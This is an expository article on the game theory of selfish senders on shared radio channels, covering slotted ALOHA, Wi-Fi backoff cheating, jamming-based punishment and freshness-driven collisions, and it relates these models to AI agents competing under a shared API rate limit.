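# Selfish transmit-or-wait games on shared channels, and AI agents competing for a rate-limited tool or API

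## Shared channels, rate limits and the decision to transmit or wait

A shared channel is a communication medium, such as a radio frequency, on which several devices send messages without a scheduler to assign turns. When two devices transmit at once, their signals overlap and the receiver usually recovers neither message. Each device with a message to send therefore has to choose repeatedly between transmitting now and waiting. Engineers began to analyse such channels around 1970, at first for devices that all follow the same rule. Later work used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study what happens when each device tries only to get its own messages through.

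AI agents now face a similar choice. Several agents may send requests to one online service that accepts only a fixed number per minute, and each must decide whether to send now or wait.

### A channel with three senders

Cut time into slots, each long enough for one message, and call the senders A, B and C. An attempt is one decision to transmit, whether or not the message gets through. A slot with no attempts is idle. A slot with exactly one is a success, and a slot with two or more is a collision, in which every message fails. Six slots might go like this:

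| Slot | Who transmits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | idle |
| 2 | A | success for A |
| 3 | B and C | collision |
| 4 | B | success for B |
| 5 | A and C | collision |
| 6 | A | success for A |

The senders made seven attempts, and three messages arrived. C tried twice and got nothing through. Slot 1 was wasted just as slots 3 and 5 were, so too much waiting also hurts the group.

### ALOHA and Wi-Fi

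The University of Hawaii had its main computer near Honolulu and colleges on several islands. People typing at remote terminals produce short bursts of data separated by long silences, so a dedicated line to each terminal would go almost unused. Abramson (1970), in *The ALOHA System*, described a cheaper arrangement: all terminals share one radio channel, and each sends a packet (a short block of data) whenever it has one. The computer acknowledges every packet that arrives intact. A terminal that receives no acknowledgement waits and sends the packet again. The wait must differ between terminals, or two packets that collided would collide again.

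Abramson also calculated how much this freedom reduces the channel's capacity. A packet gets through only if no other packet starts within one packet-length before or after it does. If the terminals together start *G* packets per packet-length, at random moments, the chance that a packet gets through is e^(−2*G*), and the rate of successes is *G*·e^(−2*G*). That rate peaks at 1/(2e), or about 18 percent of what the channel could carry if packets followed one another without gaps. This was still enough for about 160 active users, each sending a packet every 30 seconds.

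Roberts (1972), in *ALOHA Packet System With and Without Slots and Capture*, doubled ALOHA's maximum success rate by giving senders a shared clock. Packets may start only at the beginning of a slot, so a packet can collide only with others in its own slot. In this scheme, called slotted ALOHA, each sender transmits in a slot with some probability and succeeds only if no one else transmits. If senders make *G* attempts per slot on average, the rate of successes is *G*·e^(−*G*), which peaks at 1/e, about 37 percent, when *G* = 1. Even at this peak, about 37 percent of slots stay idle and 26 percent end in collision. Roberts also noted that a good FM receiver can sometimes pick out the stronger of two overlapping signals, which the basic model ignores. Canzian, Xiao and colleagues (2012), in *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha*, explain that game theorists often use slotted ALOHA because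 it makes a simple game whose outcomes they can compute exactly.

Wi-Fi descends from the same work. Abramson (2009), in *History of Communications*, traces it from Hawaii, through research at the University of California, Los Angeles, on senders that listen before they transmit, to the Wi-Fi standard of 1997. That standard uses carrier sense multiple access with collision avoidance (CSMA/CA), which Bianchi (2000) describes in *Performance Analysis of the IEEE 802.11 Distributed Coordination Function*. A station with a new packet listens, and transmits if the channel stays quiet for a set interval. If the channel is busy, the station waits for quiet and then counts down a random number of short slots. The countdown freezes whenever another station transmits. In Bianchi's example, a station draws 8, has reached 5 when another station starts to send, and later resumes from 5. Two stations collide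 only if their countdowns end in the same slot. After each failure, the station doubles the range from which it draws, up to a maximum, so that repeated collisions spread the senders out.

A station may also reserve the channel before sending a long message, by transmitting a short request and waiting for a short reply. Any collision is then between short requests and ends quickly. For this reason, *A Non-Cooperative Multiple Access Game for Timely Updates* (Gopal, Kaul and colleagues, 2020) models CSMA/CA as a slotted channel whose slots differ in length, assuming that all devices can hear one another. An idle slot is brief, and a successful slot lasts as long as a message. A collision is shorter than a successful slot if stations reserve first; otherwise it is at least as long.

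All of these schemes rely on devices following the rule. A station that always draws a short countdown transmits before its neighbours, which its owner may prefer. Canzian and colleagues mention that other researchers had already replaced the access rule in a commercial Broadcom Wi-Fi chipset with one that the user can program.

### Transmit or wait as a game

MacKenzie and Wicker, in *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, give a successful transmission the value 1 and charge each transmission a cost *c*, which stands for things like battery power. Success then pays 1 − *c*, failure pays −*c*, and waiting pays 0. For two senders in a single slot, with A's payoff written first:

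| | B transmits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A transmits** | −*c*, −*c* | 1 − *c*, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 1 − *c* | 0, 0 |

Suppose transmitting is free, so *c* = 0. If B waits, A gets 1 by transmitting and 0 by waiting. If B transmits, A gets 0 either way. Transmitting is never worse for A than waiting and is sometimes better, which makes it a weakly dominant strategy. The same is true for B.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. When transmitting is free, the cell in which both transmit is an equilibrium, because each gets 0 and would still get 0 by waiting. The two cells in which one transmits and the other waits are also equilibria, because the one who waits would gain nothing by transmitting. Although all three are equilibria, players who follow their weakly dominant strategy both transmit, and no message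 arrives.

Now suppose each transmission reduces the sender's payoff by 0.2. A still prefers to transmit if B waits (0.8 against 0), but prefers to wait if B transmits (0 against −0.2). Neither choice is dominant any more, and the cell in which both transmit is no longer an equilibrium. The two cells with a single transmitter remain equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player transmits at random with probability 0.8. When A transmits, its message gets through one time in five, so its expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, the same as from waiting. If the reduction is *c*, for any *c* between 0 and 1, the probability of transmitting is 1 − *c*. With a reduction of 0.2, a hundred slots would have about 64 collisions, 32 successes and 4 idle slots.

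MacKenzie and Wicker do not try to explain how players would reach an equilibrium, which they call a much harder problem. No player at an equilibrium can gain by changing only their own strategy, but the payoff table alone does not show that players will get there.

### Throughput and freshness

Payoffs depend on each sender's goal, which is often throughput, the number of successful transmissions per unit of time. In the six slots above, the channel's throughput was half a message per slot and A's was one third. If the senders transmit with fixed probabilities *p*, A's long-run throughput is *p*_A(1 − *p*_B)(1 − *p*_C), the chance that A transmits and the others stay silent. Each sender's throughput is about 0.15 messages per slot if all three transmit with probability one third, and zero if all three transmit in every slot.

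Other senders need to deliver fresh information. A car that broadcasts its position and speed to nearby cars, for example, gains little from delivering an old reading. The usual measure of freshness is the age of information, which Kaul, Yates and Gruteser formalized in 2012. It is the time since the newest received update was generated.

Each of the six slots is one unit long, a new reading is ready at the start of each, and A's age starts at 3. The age rises to 4 in the idle slot, then falls to 1 when A succeeds in slot 2. It doesn't fall to 0 because the reading spent one slot in transit. The age rises to 2 when B and C collide, to 3 when B succeeds, and to 4 when A collides with C. A's success in slot 6 returns it to 1. On a graph, the age forms a sawtooth, rising steadily and dropping at each of A's successes.

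The average age at the ends of the six slots is 2.5. If A's two successes had come in slots 5 and 6 instead, the ages would have been 4, 5, 6, 7, 1 and 1, averaging 4, with the same throughput for A. Age also depends on how long each slot lasts. Under CSMA/CA, another sender's success makes A's information older by the length of a whole message, while a collision between two short reservation requests adds less to its age. Gopal and colleagues show that this difference affects what a selfish sender does.

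### Agents behind one rate limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out using outside tools, such as a search engine, a database or another model. It reaches most of these tools through an API, an interface that lets one program request a service from another. Operators protect their servers with rate limiters, which refuse or delay requests above a set rate.

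The standard web response to a client that exceeds a rate limit is HTTP status 429. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines it to mean that the user "has sent too many requests in a given amount of time". The response may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before the next request, 3,600 seconds in the paper's example.

Agents compete when they share a quota. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists three per-minute caps on the use of Claude models: the number of requests, the amount of input text and the amount of output text. The caps apply to a whole organisation, so twenty agents working on unrelated tasks for one firm may draw on a single allowance, and a busy agent can use up what the others need.

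A cap of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one request per second, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, so the API can refuse a short burst even when the minute's total is low. The API uses a token bucket, which refills with permits at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request uses some permits, and if too few remain, the request gets a 429 error. Some refusals are unrelated to crowding. Anthropic says that an organisation that reaches its spending limit receives status 400 and a message stating when access resumes, so an agent gains nothing by retrying a few seconds later.

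Sending a request corresponds to attempting a transmission, and the limiter's time window corresponds to a slot. A simple radio channel has a capacity of 1, meaning one message can get through per slot. A server has some capacity *C*, usually larger, and is overloaded when the attempts in one window exceed *C*, though a token-bucket limiter still serves the requests that fit. The agents may also know less than the senders in the theory. MacKenzie and Wicker assume that every sender knows how many others are contending, whereas an agent that receives a 429 error from Anthropic learns which cap it hit and how long to wait, but has to guess what the other agents will do next.

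### The collision trap

A collision trap is an equilibrium in which everyone transmits, no attempt succeeds, and nobody gains by waiting alone. The two-sender game with no penalty for transmitting has one. If only A waits, B gets through and A still gets nothing. With three senders, one sender waiting doesn't even help the others, because the remaining two still collide. Two of the three would have to wait in the same slot for a message to get through. The mixed equilibrium with a penalty of 0.2 per attempt is wasteful but isn't a trap, because about a third of its slots carry a message.

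A simple shortage of capacity can look like a trap to the agents. If 100 requests reach a server in a minute when it can handle only 60, 40 have to wait, and their agents get a run of refusals. But the server is working at full capacity, so restraint would not get more requests served in that minute. A log full of 429s is therefore weak evidence of a trap. To tell the two apart, one has to compare the number of completed requests with capacity.

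Collisions can also happen without any selfish choice. Abramson's terminals followed a fixed procedure, but he expected that with enough of them the channel "clogs up with repeated packets", as overlaps caused repeats and repeats caused more overlaps. When Bianchi simulated 20 Wi-Fi stations that obeyed the standard under a load that kept growing, throughput rose to 74 percent of the channel's rate for a time, then settled at 68 percent. An engineer can address this problem with a better rule because the devices will follow it, but a better rule is not enough in a collision trap, where a sender who expects the others to ignore it gains nothing by obeying.

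MacKenzie and Wicker thought that game theory suits computers better than people, because a programmer can make a device behave rationally. Their reasoning fits a radio whose payoffs are written into its software. A language model acts on its instructions and on habits from training, and it may or may not treat a crowded API as a contest. An API server also need not drop every request when too many arrive. This leaves open whether agents sharing an API have the same incentive to attempt as radios sharing a channel, and whether that incentive leads to the same bad outcome.

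## Theory: selfish senders who want throughput

The two-sender game extends to any number of senders, *N*, with the same payoffs. A success earns 1, waiting earns 0, and each attempt subtracts *c*. Whether selfish play ruins the channel depends mainly on the size of *c* and on what the receiver can do with overlapping messages.

### When attempts are free

If *c* = 0, a sender's expected payoff is its throughput, and always transmitting is weakly dominant for any number of senders, as it is for two. Canzian and colleagues use this fact to show that a set of transmission probabilities is an equilibrium exactly when at least one sender always transmits. If nobody always transmits, each sender has some chance of finding the slot empty and would gain by transmitting more often, so the set is not an equilibrium. If sender A always transmits, nobody else can succeed, so none of the others gains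 by changing, and A is already playing its weakly dominant strategy. Canzian and colleagues measure payoff by the logarithm of throughput, because an extra message matters more to a sender that gets few through. The logarithm rises with throughput, so the equilibria are the same.

These equilibria differ widely in throughput. If each of ten senders either always transmits or always waits, there are 1,024 combinations, and every one is an equilibrium except the one in which all ten wait. In ten of them, a single sender succeeds in every slot and the other nine get nothing. In the remaining 1,013, including the collision trap in which all ten transmit, at least two senders collide in every slot and no message arrives.

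A channel carries the most messages when a single sender holds it. But a waiting sender loses nothing by transmitting, and once it does, the holder gets nothing through either. Nothing in the game favors A over B as the holder. Canzian and colleagues therefore expect every sender to transmit all the time and the network to collapse.

### When attempts cost something

As with two senders, any positive cost of transmitting removes the collision trap, but the equilibria in which one sender holds the channel remain. They become more stable, because a sender that interrupts the holder now incurs that cost. They still give one sender all the throughput and the other, identical senders none, so most papers study the equilibrium in which all senders transmit with the same probability, *t*.

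An attempt succeeds if the other *N* − 1 senders wait, which has probability (1 − *t*)^(*N*−1). On average, then, an attempt is worth (1 − *t*)^(*N*−1) − *c*, and waiting is worth 0. A sender has no reason to choose at random unless these are equal, so at the equilibrium

(1 − *t*)^(*N*−1) = *c*, or *t* = 1 − *c*^(1/(*N*−1)).

Inaltekin, Chiang and Poor (2012), in *Selfish Random Access*, prove a more general version that allows for noise and for senders with different costs. In their model only failed attempts have a cost, so a cost of 0.25 there corresponds to *c* = 0.2 here. They also find equilibria in which only some senders take part. These senders randomize between transmitting and waiting, and the others stay silent because each would face one more competitor than a participant does.

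At the symmetric equilibrium every attempt succeeds with probability *c*, so total throughput is *N* × *t* × *c*. For ten senders:

| Cost of an attempt, *c* | Probability of transmitting, *t* | Attempts per slot | Successes per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.387 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.164 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 0.005 |

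If ten senders cooperated to deliver as many messages as possible, each would transmit with probability 0.1, and a message would get through in about 39% of slots. Selfish senders come fairly close to that when *c* = 0.2. When *c* = 0.01, they make four attempts per slot between them, and a message gets through in only 4% of slots.

The senders' net payoff is zero in both cases. With *c* = 0.2, each sender delivers about 0.033 messages per slot, and its attempts subtract 0.164 × 0.2, also about 0.033, from its payoff. With *c* = 0.01, both figures are about 0.004. As in the two-sender game, an attempt is worth no more on average than waiting. Lowering *c* therefore doesn't make the senders better off, because the extra collisions cancel the gain. As *c* approaches 0, *t* approaches 1 and throughput approaches 0, which leaves the senders close to the collision trap.

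A cost of 0.387 brings selfish throughput up to the cooperative maximum. MacKenzie and Wicker found that the right cost does the same in a game that lasts many slots, where senders arrive at random, leave once they succeed, and may value a later success less than an early one. As the number of waiting senders grows, the attempts per slot approach −ln *c* and the successes per slot approach −*c* ln *c*. The success rate peaks when *c* is 1/e, where it also equals 1/e, the most that slotted ALOHA can carry with many senders. But MacKenzie and Wicker point out that nobody can set the cost directly.

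A cooperating group that counts the cost of its attempts would accept a throughput slightly below 0.39. With ten senders and *c* = 0.2, the group's total net payoff is highest when each sender transmits with probability 0.066. That payoff is about 0.22 per slot, compared with zero at the selfish equilibrium.

Badia's 2021 letter *Impact of Transmission Cost on Age of Information at Nash Equilibrium*, which is mainly about senders who want fresh information, gives the equilibrium as *t* = 1 − *c* and the group's best probability as (1 − *c*)/*N* for any number of senders. When attempts have a cost, both formulas are correct only for two senders. Antoniadis, Fdida and colleagues derive 1 − *c* for two senders in *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012), and compare that case to the game of chicken. With ten senders and *c* = 0.2, Badia's formula gives an equilibrium of 0.8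 instead of 0.164. If all ten transmitted with probability 0.8, an attempt would succeed about once in two million tries, so any sender would rather wait.

The mistake doesn't affect Badia's conclusions about this game, which depend only on the zero payoff. The price of anarchy compares the best joint outcome with the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability compares it with the best equilibrium. Badia finds both to be infinite, but excludes equilibria with a single holder as unfair. If those are included, the price of stability is 1, because a lone holder earns 1 − *c* in every slot and no joint plan can earn more.

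Antoniadis and colleagues also model senders who give some weight to one another's throughput, and more weight when the channel is quiet. A small weight raises throughput on an overloaded channel but lowers it on an underused one, because senders who were already too cautious hold back further.

### Receivers that can handle several messages

In the basic game, any overlap destroys every message. Real receivers can recover some overlapping messages, and MacKenzie and Wicker let the number of successes in a slot depend on the number of attempts in almost any way.

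One of their examples is capture, which Roberts had already noted: the receiver picks out the strongest signal if it is sufficiently stronger than the next. They place the senders at random in a circle around the receiver, and under their assumptions the chance that one message survives a collision doesn't depend on how many senders collide. If this chance is one half, then as the penalty for an attempt approaches zero, everyone transmits in every slot and a message still gets through in half the slots on average. The best possible control of a large population would achieve 0.57 messages per slot, so selfishness reduces throughput by about an eighth. If the chance is one quarter, selfish senders get 0.25 against a best of 0.45. A receiver that always captures the strongest signal delivers one message per slot no matter how selfish the senders are.

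If each sender picks one of *q* separate channels at random, throughput is *q* times that of a single channel, or −*qc* ln *c* with many senders. It still collapses as *c* approaches zero. Ten channels carry about 3.2 messages per slot when *c* = 0.2, close to the maximum of 3.7, but fewer than 0.5 when *c* = 0.01.

Inaltekin and colleagues study a receiver that can decode up to *T* messages in a slot but loses all of them if more arrive. For ten senders, the highest throughput is about 0.39 when *T* = 1, 0.9 when *T* = 2, 1.51 when *T* = 3 and 6.97 when *T* = 9. They label these figures as results for a noisy channel, but the numbers fit one without noise. With *T* = 9, the receiver loses messages only when all ten senders transmit at once. But if an attempt costs 0.01, each sender transmits with probability 0.999 at the symmetric equilibrium, so all ten transmit in nearly every slot and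 throughput is 0.1 instead of a possible 6.97.

So a large capacity gives little protection if exceeding it destroys every message. Capture protects the channel, even though it delivers at most one message per slot, because one message can still get through when everyone transmits.

Inaltekin and colleagues suggest that an operator could also restrain the senders by exaggerating the noise on the channel. In an example with five senders and a failure cost of 0.1, the operator announces that 80 percent of messages fail even without a collision, when none do. The senders then transmit less, and throughput roughly doubles, to the cooperative maximum of about 0.41. This works only if the senders trust the announcement over their own success rates.

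### Senders with a limited budget

A cost per attempt can restrain senders, and so can a limit on the number of attempts, which suits battery-powered devices. *An Analysis of Generalized Slotted-Aloha Protocols* (Ma, Misra and Rubenstein, 2009) gives each sender a budget, the largest fraction of slots in which it may transmit. Each sender chooses one probability of transmitting after a success and another after a failure.

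This extra choice helps senders who cooperate, because one that has just succeeded can keep transmitting while the others, having failed, mostly hold back. Two senders can approach a total of 2/3 of a message per slot, and the total stays above 1/2 for any number of senders, compared with 0.37 for ordinary slotted ALOHA. However, a sender may wait a long time for its turn. The extra choice doesn't help selfish senders with unlimited budgets. As before, each does best by always transmitting, so nothing gets through.

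To see what budgets change, Ma and colleagues let one sender, the leader, fix its two probabilities first. The other, the follower, then picks whatever gives it the most throughput, and the leader plans for that response. They solved this game numerically for two senders with equal budgets:

- With budgets below 1/3, both senders use everything they have and do equally well. A larger budget means more throughput for each. Close to 1/3, they behave almost like cooperating senders, and their combined throughput approaches 2/3.
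- Between 1/3 and 2/3 they still use their full budgets and do about equally well, but a larger budget now gives each of them less, because the additional attempts mostly collide.
- Above 2/3 the leader gains at the follower's expense. After a failure it always transmits again in the next slot, so the follower can succeed only after the leader has had a success. The follower ends up leaving part of its budget unused.

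Ma and colleagues then had both senders choose at the same time. With budgets of 0.5, they compared a mild strategy, similar to what cooperating senders would use, with a greedy one. The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each sender gets more throughput by being greedy whatever the other does, but both get less when both are greedy than when both are mild.

With larger budgets, each sender chooses between the leader's strategy and the follower's. A follower gets a throughput between 0.1233 and 0.25. A leader can get 0.3595, but gets nothing if the other sender also plays leader. There are two equilibria, each with one leader and one follower, and both senders would prefer to be the leader.

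### Senders who need a fixed rate

If a selfish sender needs only a certain throughput, as for a voice call, it has no reason to transmit more often than that requires. In *Fixed-Rate Equilibrium in Wireless Collision Channels* (2007), Menache and Shimkin studied senders that each transmit just often enough to meet a fixed demand. They proved that this game has two equilibria or none, apart from borderline cases with exactly one.

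Suppose two senders each need 0.16 messages per slot. If both transmit with probability *p*, each succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which equals 0.16 when *p* is 0.2 or 0.8. Both are equilibria with the same throughput, but the one at 0.8 is worse because each sender makes four times as many attempts. Neither sender can escape it on its own, because a sender that cut back while the other stayed at 0.8 would fall short of its demand.

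With more senders and unequal demands, every sender still transmits less often in one equilibrium than in the other. Menache and Shimkin compare the two equilibria by the total power that the senders use. The good equilibrium uses the least power that can meet the demands, so the price of stability is 1, but the price of anarchy has no upper limit. If two senders each need to deliver 0.01 messages per slot, they transmit 1 percent of the time in the good equilibrium and 99 percent of the time in the bad one.

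With *N* senders, equilibria exist whenever the demands add up to no more than (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N*−1), which is 0.39 for ten senders and never falls below 1/e. For identical senders, this is also the most the channel can carry, so selfishness doesn't reduce the load they can share, provided they find the good equilibrium.

Menache and Shimkin propose a rule for finding the good equilibrium. Each sender measures how often the others are all silent, divides its own demand by that fraction, and moves its transmission probability towards the result. If both senders in the example start at 0.5 and move all the way to the result each time, they go to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.21, and settle at 0.2. They also settle at 0.2 if they start at 0.79. But if they start at 0.81, each responds to the other's frequent transmissions by raising its own probability to 0.84. The rule then calls for a probability above 1,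 so both transmit in every slot and neither gets anything through. The bad equilibrium is thus the boundary between recovery and collapse. Antoniadis and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier work on a related two-sender game, where only one of the two intermediate equilibria is stable and permanent deadlock is also stable.

Capture can remove the bad equilibrium. *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture* (Hsu and Su, 2010) shows that if the receiver always gets the strongest signal, and senders do not know how strong their own signals will be, there is exactly one equilibrium for any set of demands the channel can meet. The paper also finds that selfish senders can end up worse off when they can measure their own channels. Each sender then saves power by transmitting only when its signal will be strong. This makes the competing signals closer in strength, so a receiver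 that needs one signal to be clearly stronger than the rest is less likely to find one.

### Cheating in Wi-Fi

A Wi-Fi station draws its countdown from a range called the contention window. *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks* (Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues, 2005) analyses stations that cheat by shortening this window. A cheater picks a short window *W* and does not double it after a collision. It then transmits in each countdown slot with probability 2/(*W* + 1), which is about 6 percent for a window of 30 and 100 percent for a window of 1.

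In one simulation, 20 stations shared a 2-megabit channel and always had something to send. When one of them cheated, its throughput rose steadily as its window shrank, and the honest stations' throughput fell.

With several cheaters, the results match those for free attempts in slotted ALOHA. At least one cheater has a window of 1 at every equilibrium. If only one does, it takes the entire channel, but if two or more do, the channel collapses and nobody gets anything. For *C* cheaters who can choose any window up to *W*max, the number of equilibria is *W*max^*C* − (*W*max − 1)^*C*. Two cheaters with windows of up to 32 have 63 equilibria, and in 62 of them a single cheater holds the channel. These counts don't show which equilibrium the cheaters will reach, and Čagalj and colleagues still consider collapse the most likely result because every cheater wants as much of the channel as it can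 get.

The cheaters would all do better with a longer window. When ten of the 20 stations cheated, the best common window was 30. This is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, because any cheater could gain by shortening its own window. Čagalj and colleagues make it an equilibrium by having the cheaters police one another.

Each cheater listens to the channel for a while and compares the others' throughput with its own. If another station is ahead by more than a set margin, such as 5 percent, the cheater treats it as a deviator. Wi-Fi shares the channel unevenly over short periods, so this test is sometimes wrong. In a simulation of 30 stations with identical windows, one still came out 6 percent ahead. A wider margin reduces false positives but misses stations that shorten their windows only slightly.

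Cheaters punish a deviator by jamming it. A cheater reads the start of each frame (Wi-Fi's term for a packet) and, if the frame comes from the deviator, transmits over the rest so that the receiver can't recover the data. The jamming lasts just long enough to cancel the deviator's gain. If the deviator had twice the cheater's throughput during 20 seconds of observation, the cheater jams it for another 20 seconds, and both deliver the same amount over the 40 seconds. A station therefore gains nothing by using a shorter window than the others.

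A deviator that notices the jamming can respond by lengthening its window, five steps at a time in the simulations. This table gives the average throughput in bytes per second for ten cheaters and ten honest stations, with jamming in use throughout:

| | Deviators keep their short windows | Deviators lengthen their windows |
|---|---|---|
| **One deviator, window 10** | 7,650 | 11,577 |
| Other cheaters | 7,826 | 11,448 |
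| Honest stations | 1,286 | 2,318 |
| **Three deviators, windows 5, 10 and 15** | 2,565 to 2,843 | 10,185 to 10,356 |
| Other cheaters | 2,544 | 10,172 |
| Honest stations | 270 | 1,981 |

If the deviators ignore the jamming, all the cheaters end up with roughly equal but low throughput. When the deviators respond by returning to a window of 30, everyone's throughput rises.

The cheaters can also find the best window without knowing how many stations there are. One of them lengthens its window slightly and then jams the others, which now appear to be deviating, until they do the same. If throughput has improved by at least 10 percent, they do this again. In a simulation, seven cheaters started with windows of 5 and stopped at 20, where their combined throughput was highest.

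This outcome is efficient only for the cheaters. Even in the better column of the table, an honest station gets about a fifth of what a cheater gets. Čagalj and colleagues expect that honest users would eventually start cheating too, and argue that the network would then perform at least as well as ordinary Wi-Fi.

### Punishment without jamming

In *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs*, Banchs, Ortin and colleagues (2013) object that jamming selected frames requires functions that ordinary Wi-Fi devices lack. Cheating had become easier, because a newer version of the standard let users change the contention window with a simple command. Banchs and colleagues therefore use the window for punishment as well. A station shortens its own window when it sees others getting more than it does.

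This punishment is less targeted than jamming, because the extra transmissions collide with everybody's messages. Other honest stations may mistake it for cheating and respond in the same way, until all of them have short windows and throughput collapses. To prevent this, each station raises its transmission probability in proportion to how far it has fallen behind the others, but also adjusts it back towards the value that is best for the whole network.

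Banchs and colleagues prove that when every station follows the rule, the stations settle at the best common window from any starting point. They also prove that a station gains nothing by departing from the rule. They confirm the behaviour in simulations and run a prototype on off-the-shelf hardware in a small testbed to show that real devices can carry out the rule.

Punishment may still be too weak in practice. In numerical experiments in *The effect of selfish behavior in mobile networks using CSMA/CA* (Queseth, 2005), the other users had difficulty punishing a greedy user enough to discourage it. They needed time to detect the cheating, and capture limited how long they could punish it.

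### Selfish Wi-Fi on real devices

The incentive to cheat exists outside simulations. Raya, Hubaux and Aad (2004), in *DOMINO*, made small changes to the driver of a standard Wi-Fi card, and the altered card got more throughput at the expense of stations with unmodified drivers. The experiment tested whether a card gains by cheating against honest ones. Testing the collapse that theory predicts when everyone cheats would require a network full of altered cards.

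According to Raya and colleagues, the easiest trick is to use a short countdown. A station can also transmit before the compulsory quiet interval ends, or overstate how long its message will last so that its neighbours stay silent. It can deliberately corrupt other stations' frames too, which makes those stations double their windows.

DOMINO is software that checks for all of these from the access point, the device that connects a hotspot's users to the internet. It requires no change to the users' equipment. To avoid punishing a station for bad luck, it acts only after repeated suspicious readings, and it lowers the station's count each time the station passes a test. The operator can then charge the cheater, slow its service or disconnect it.

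Raya and colleagues use estimates of each station's countdowns, rather than its throughput, as their main evidence of cheating, because a video stream naturally uses more of the channel than a voice call. Čagalj and colleagues, who relied on throughput to keep their model simple, agree that countdowns are the better measure when stations carry different kinds of traffic. But a station with little to send also leaves long gaps between messages, which look like long countdowns from outside, so a cheater with little to send can seem to wait longer than it does.

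## Theory: selfish senders who want fresh information

A sender that wants throughput loses nothing while it waits. A sender that wants freshness does, because its last delivered update keeps getting older. How much older depends on what fills the slot, and Gopal and colleagues build a one-slot game on this fact. In their model of CSMA/CA, an idle slot has length σ_I, a success σ_S and a collision σ_C. If a sender's age is Δ at the start of the slot, its age at the end is:

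| What happens in the slot | Age at the end |
|---|---|
| The sender transmits alone | σ_S |
| Nobody transmits | Δ + σ_I |
| One other sender transmits alone | Δ + σ_S |
| Two or more senders transmit | Δ + σ_C |

There is no penalty for attempting to transmit, and every sender always has a new reading. Each sender knows the age of everyone's information and tries to minimize the age of its own at the end of the slot.

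### When a collision is shorter than a message

Suppose that collisions last no longer than successes, so σ_C ≤ σ_S. Sender A can then compare its two choices in each situation it might face:

- **Nobody else transmits.** A's age becomes σ_S if it transmits and Δ + σ_I if it waits. An update is already σ_S old when it arrives, so Δ is never below σ_S, and A does better by transmitting.
- **One other sender transmits.** A's age becomes Δ + σ_C if it transmits and Δ + σ_S if it waits. A does better by transmitting if collisions are shorter than successes, and equally well if they are the same length.
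- **Two or more others transmit.** The slot is a collision whatever A does, and its age becomes Δ + σ_C.

Transmitting is therefore weakly dominant, as it is for senders who want throughput and face no penalty for transmitting. When B transmits, a sender who wants throughput gets nothing from the slot whether it transmits or waits, but a sender who wants fresh information gains by destroying B's message, because a short collision ages its information less than waiting through a long success. For example, if a success lasts 1.01, a collision lasts a tenth of that and A's age is 3.03, then A's age at the end of the slot is 3.13 if it collides with B and 4.04 if it lets B finish.

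This removes the equilibria in which one sender has the channel to itself. If only one sender always transmits, each of the others would rather collide with it than wait. When collisions are strictly shorter than successes, every equilibrium has at least two senders who always transmit, so no message arrives.

In this game, Wi-Fi's short reservation requests remove the only thing that might have deterred a selfish sender from colliding.

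Part of the incentive comes from how the game is scored. Age rises at the same rate during a collision as during B's message, so A's age is lower after a collision only because the slot ends sooner. A's only real gain is an earlier chance to try again, which has no value if the same senders collide again. Ten short collisions in a row add as much to everyone's age as sending one message would, without delivering anything.

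### When a collision is longer than a message

If σ_C is larger than σ_S, A still prefers to transmit when nobody else does but prefers to wait when exactly one other sender transmits, so neither choice is dominant.

With two senders, long collisions eliminate the collision trap, because each would rather let the other finish than collide. With three or more, the trap remains, because if all the others transmit, they collide whether or not the remaining sender waits. A long collision deters a sender only when its own attempt would cause the collision. In the throughput game, by contrast, a cost per attempt removes the trap for any number of senders.

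If nobody randomizes, the equilibria are therefore those with exactly one transmitter or at least three. There is also a mixed equilibrium for some combinations of ages. Let *P*₀ be the probability that none of the other senders transmits and *P*₁ the probability that exactly one does. Compared with waiting, transmitting lowers A's age by Δ + σ_I − σ_S in the first case and raises it by σ_C − σ_S in the second. In all other cases it makes no difference. A is indifferent when

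*P*₀ × (Δ + σ_I − σ_S) = *P*₁ × (σ_C − σ_S).

If sender *j* transmits with probability *t*_j, the ratio *P*₁/*P*₀ equals the sum of the other senders' odds of transmitting, *t*_j/(1 − *t*_j). So for every sender *i*,

Σ_{j≠i} *t*_j/(1 − *t*_j) = (Δ_i + σ_I − σ_S)/(σ_C − σ_S).

Gopal and colleagues work through examples with three senders, σ_S = 1.01, σ_I = 0.01 and collisions twice as long as successes. When the senders' ages are 2, 3 and 3 message lengths, the right-hand sides are 1.01, 2.01 and 2.01, which add up to 5.03. Each sender's odds appear in two of the three equations, so the three odds add up to half of 5.03, or 2.51. Sender 1's odds are 2.51 − 1.01 = 1.50, which is a probability of 0.601. The table also shows what happens when the third sender's age rises to 4.

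| Ages, in message lengths | Probabilities of transmitting | Chances of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3 | 0.601, 0.336, 0.336 | 0.265, 0.089, 0.089 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.667, 0.501, 0.005 | 0.331, 0.166, 0.0008 |

Assuming that collisions last twice as long as messages is generous, because two messages of equal length that start together also end together. Real collisions between messages therefore last only about as long as successful transmissions. If two senders both have an age of 3 message lengths and collisions are twice as long as a message, each sender transmits with probability 0.67, and a message gets through in 44 percent of slots. If collisions are only 10 percent longer than a message, each transmits with probability 0.95, and a message gets through in 9 percent of slots.

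### Why the stalest sender transmits least

In the second row of the table, the sender with the oldest information almost never transmits. Gopal and colleagues prove more generally that, at the mixed equilibrium with three or more senders, a sender transmits less as its information gets older, and the others transmit more. They conclude that that sender's information will keep getting older.

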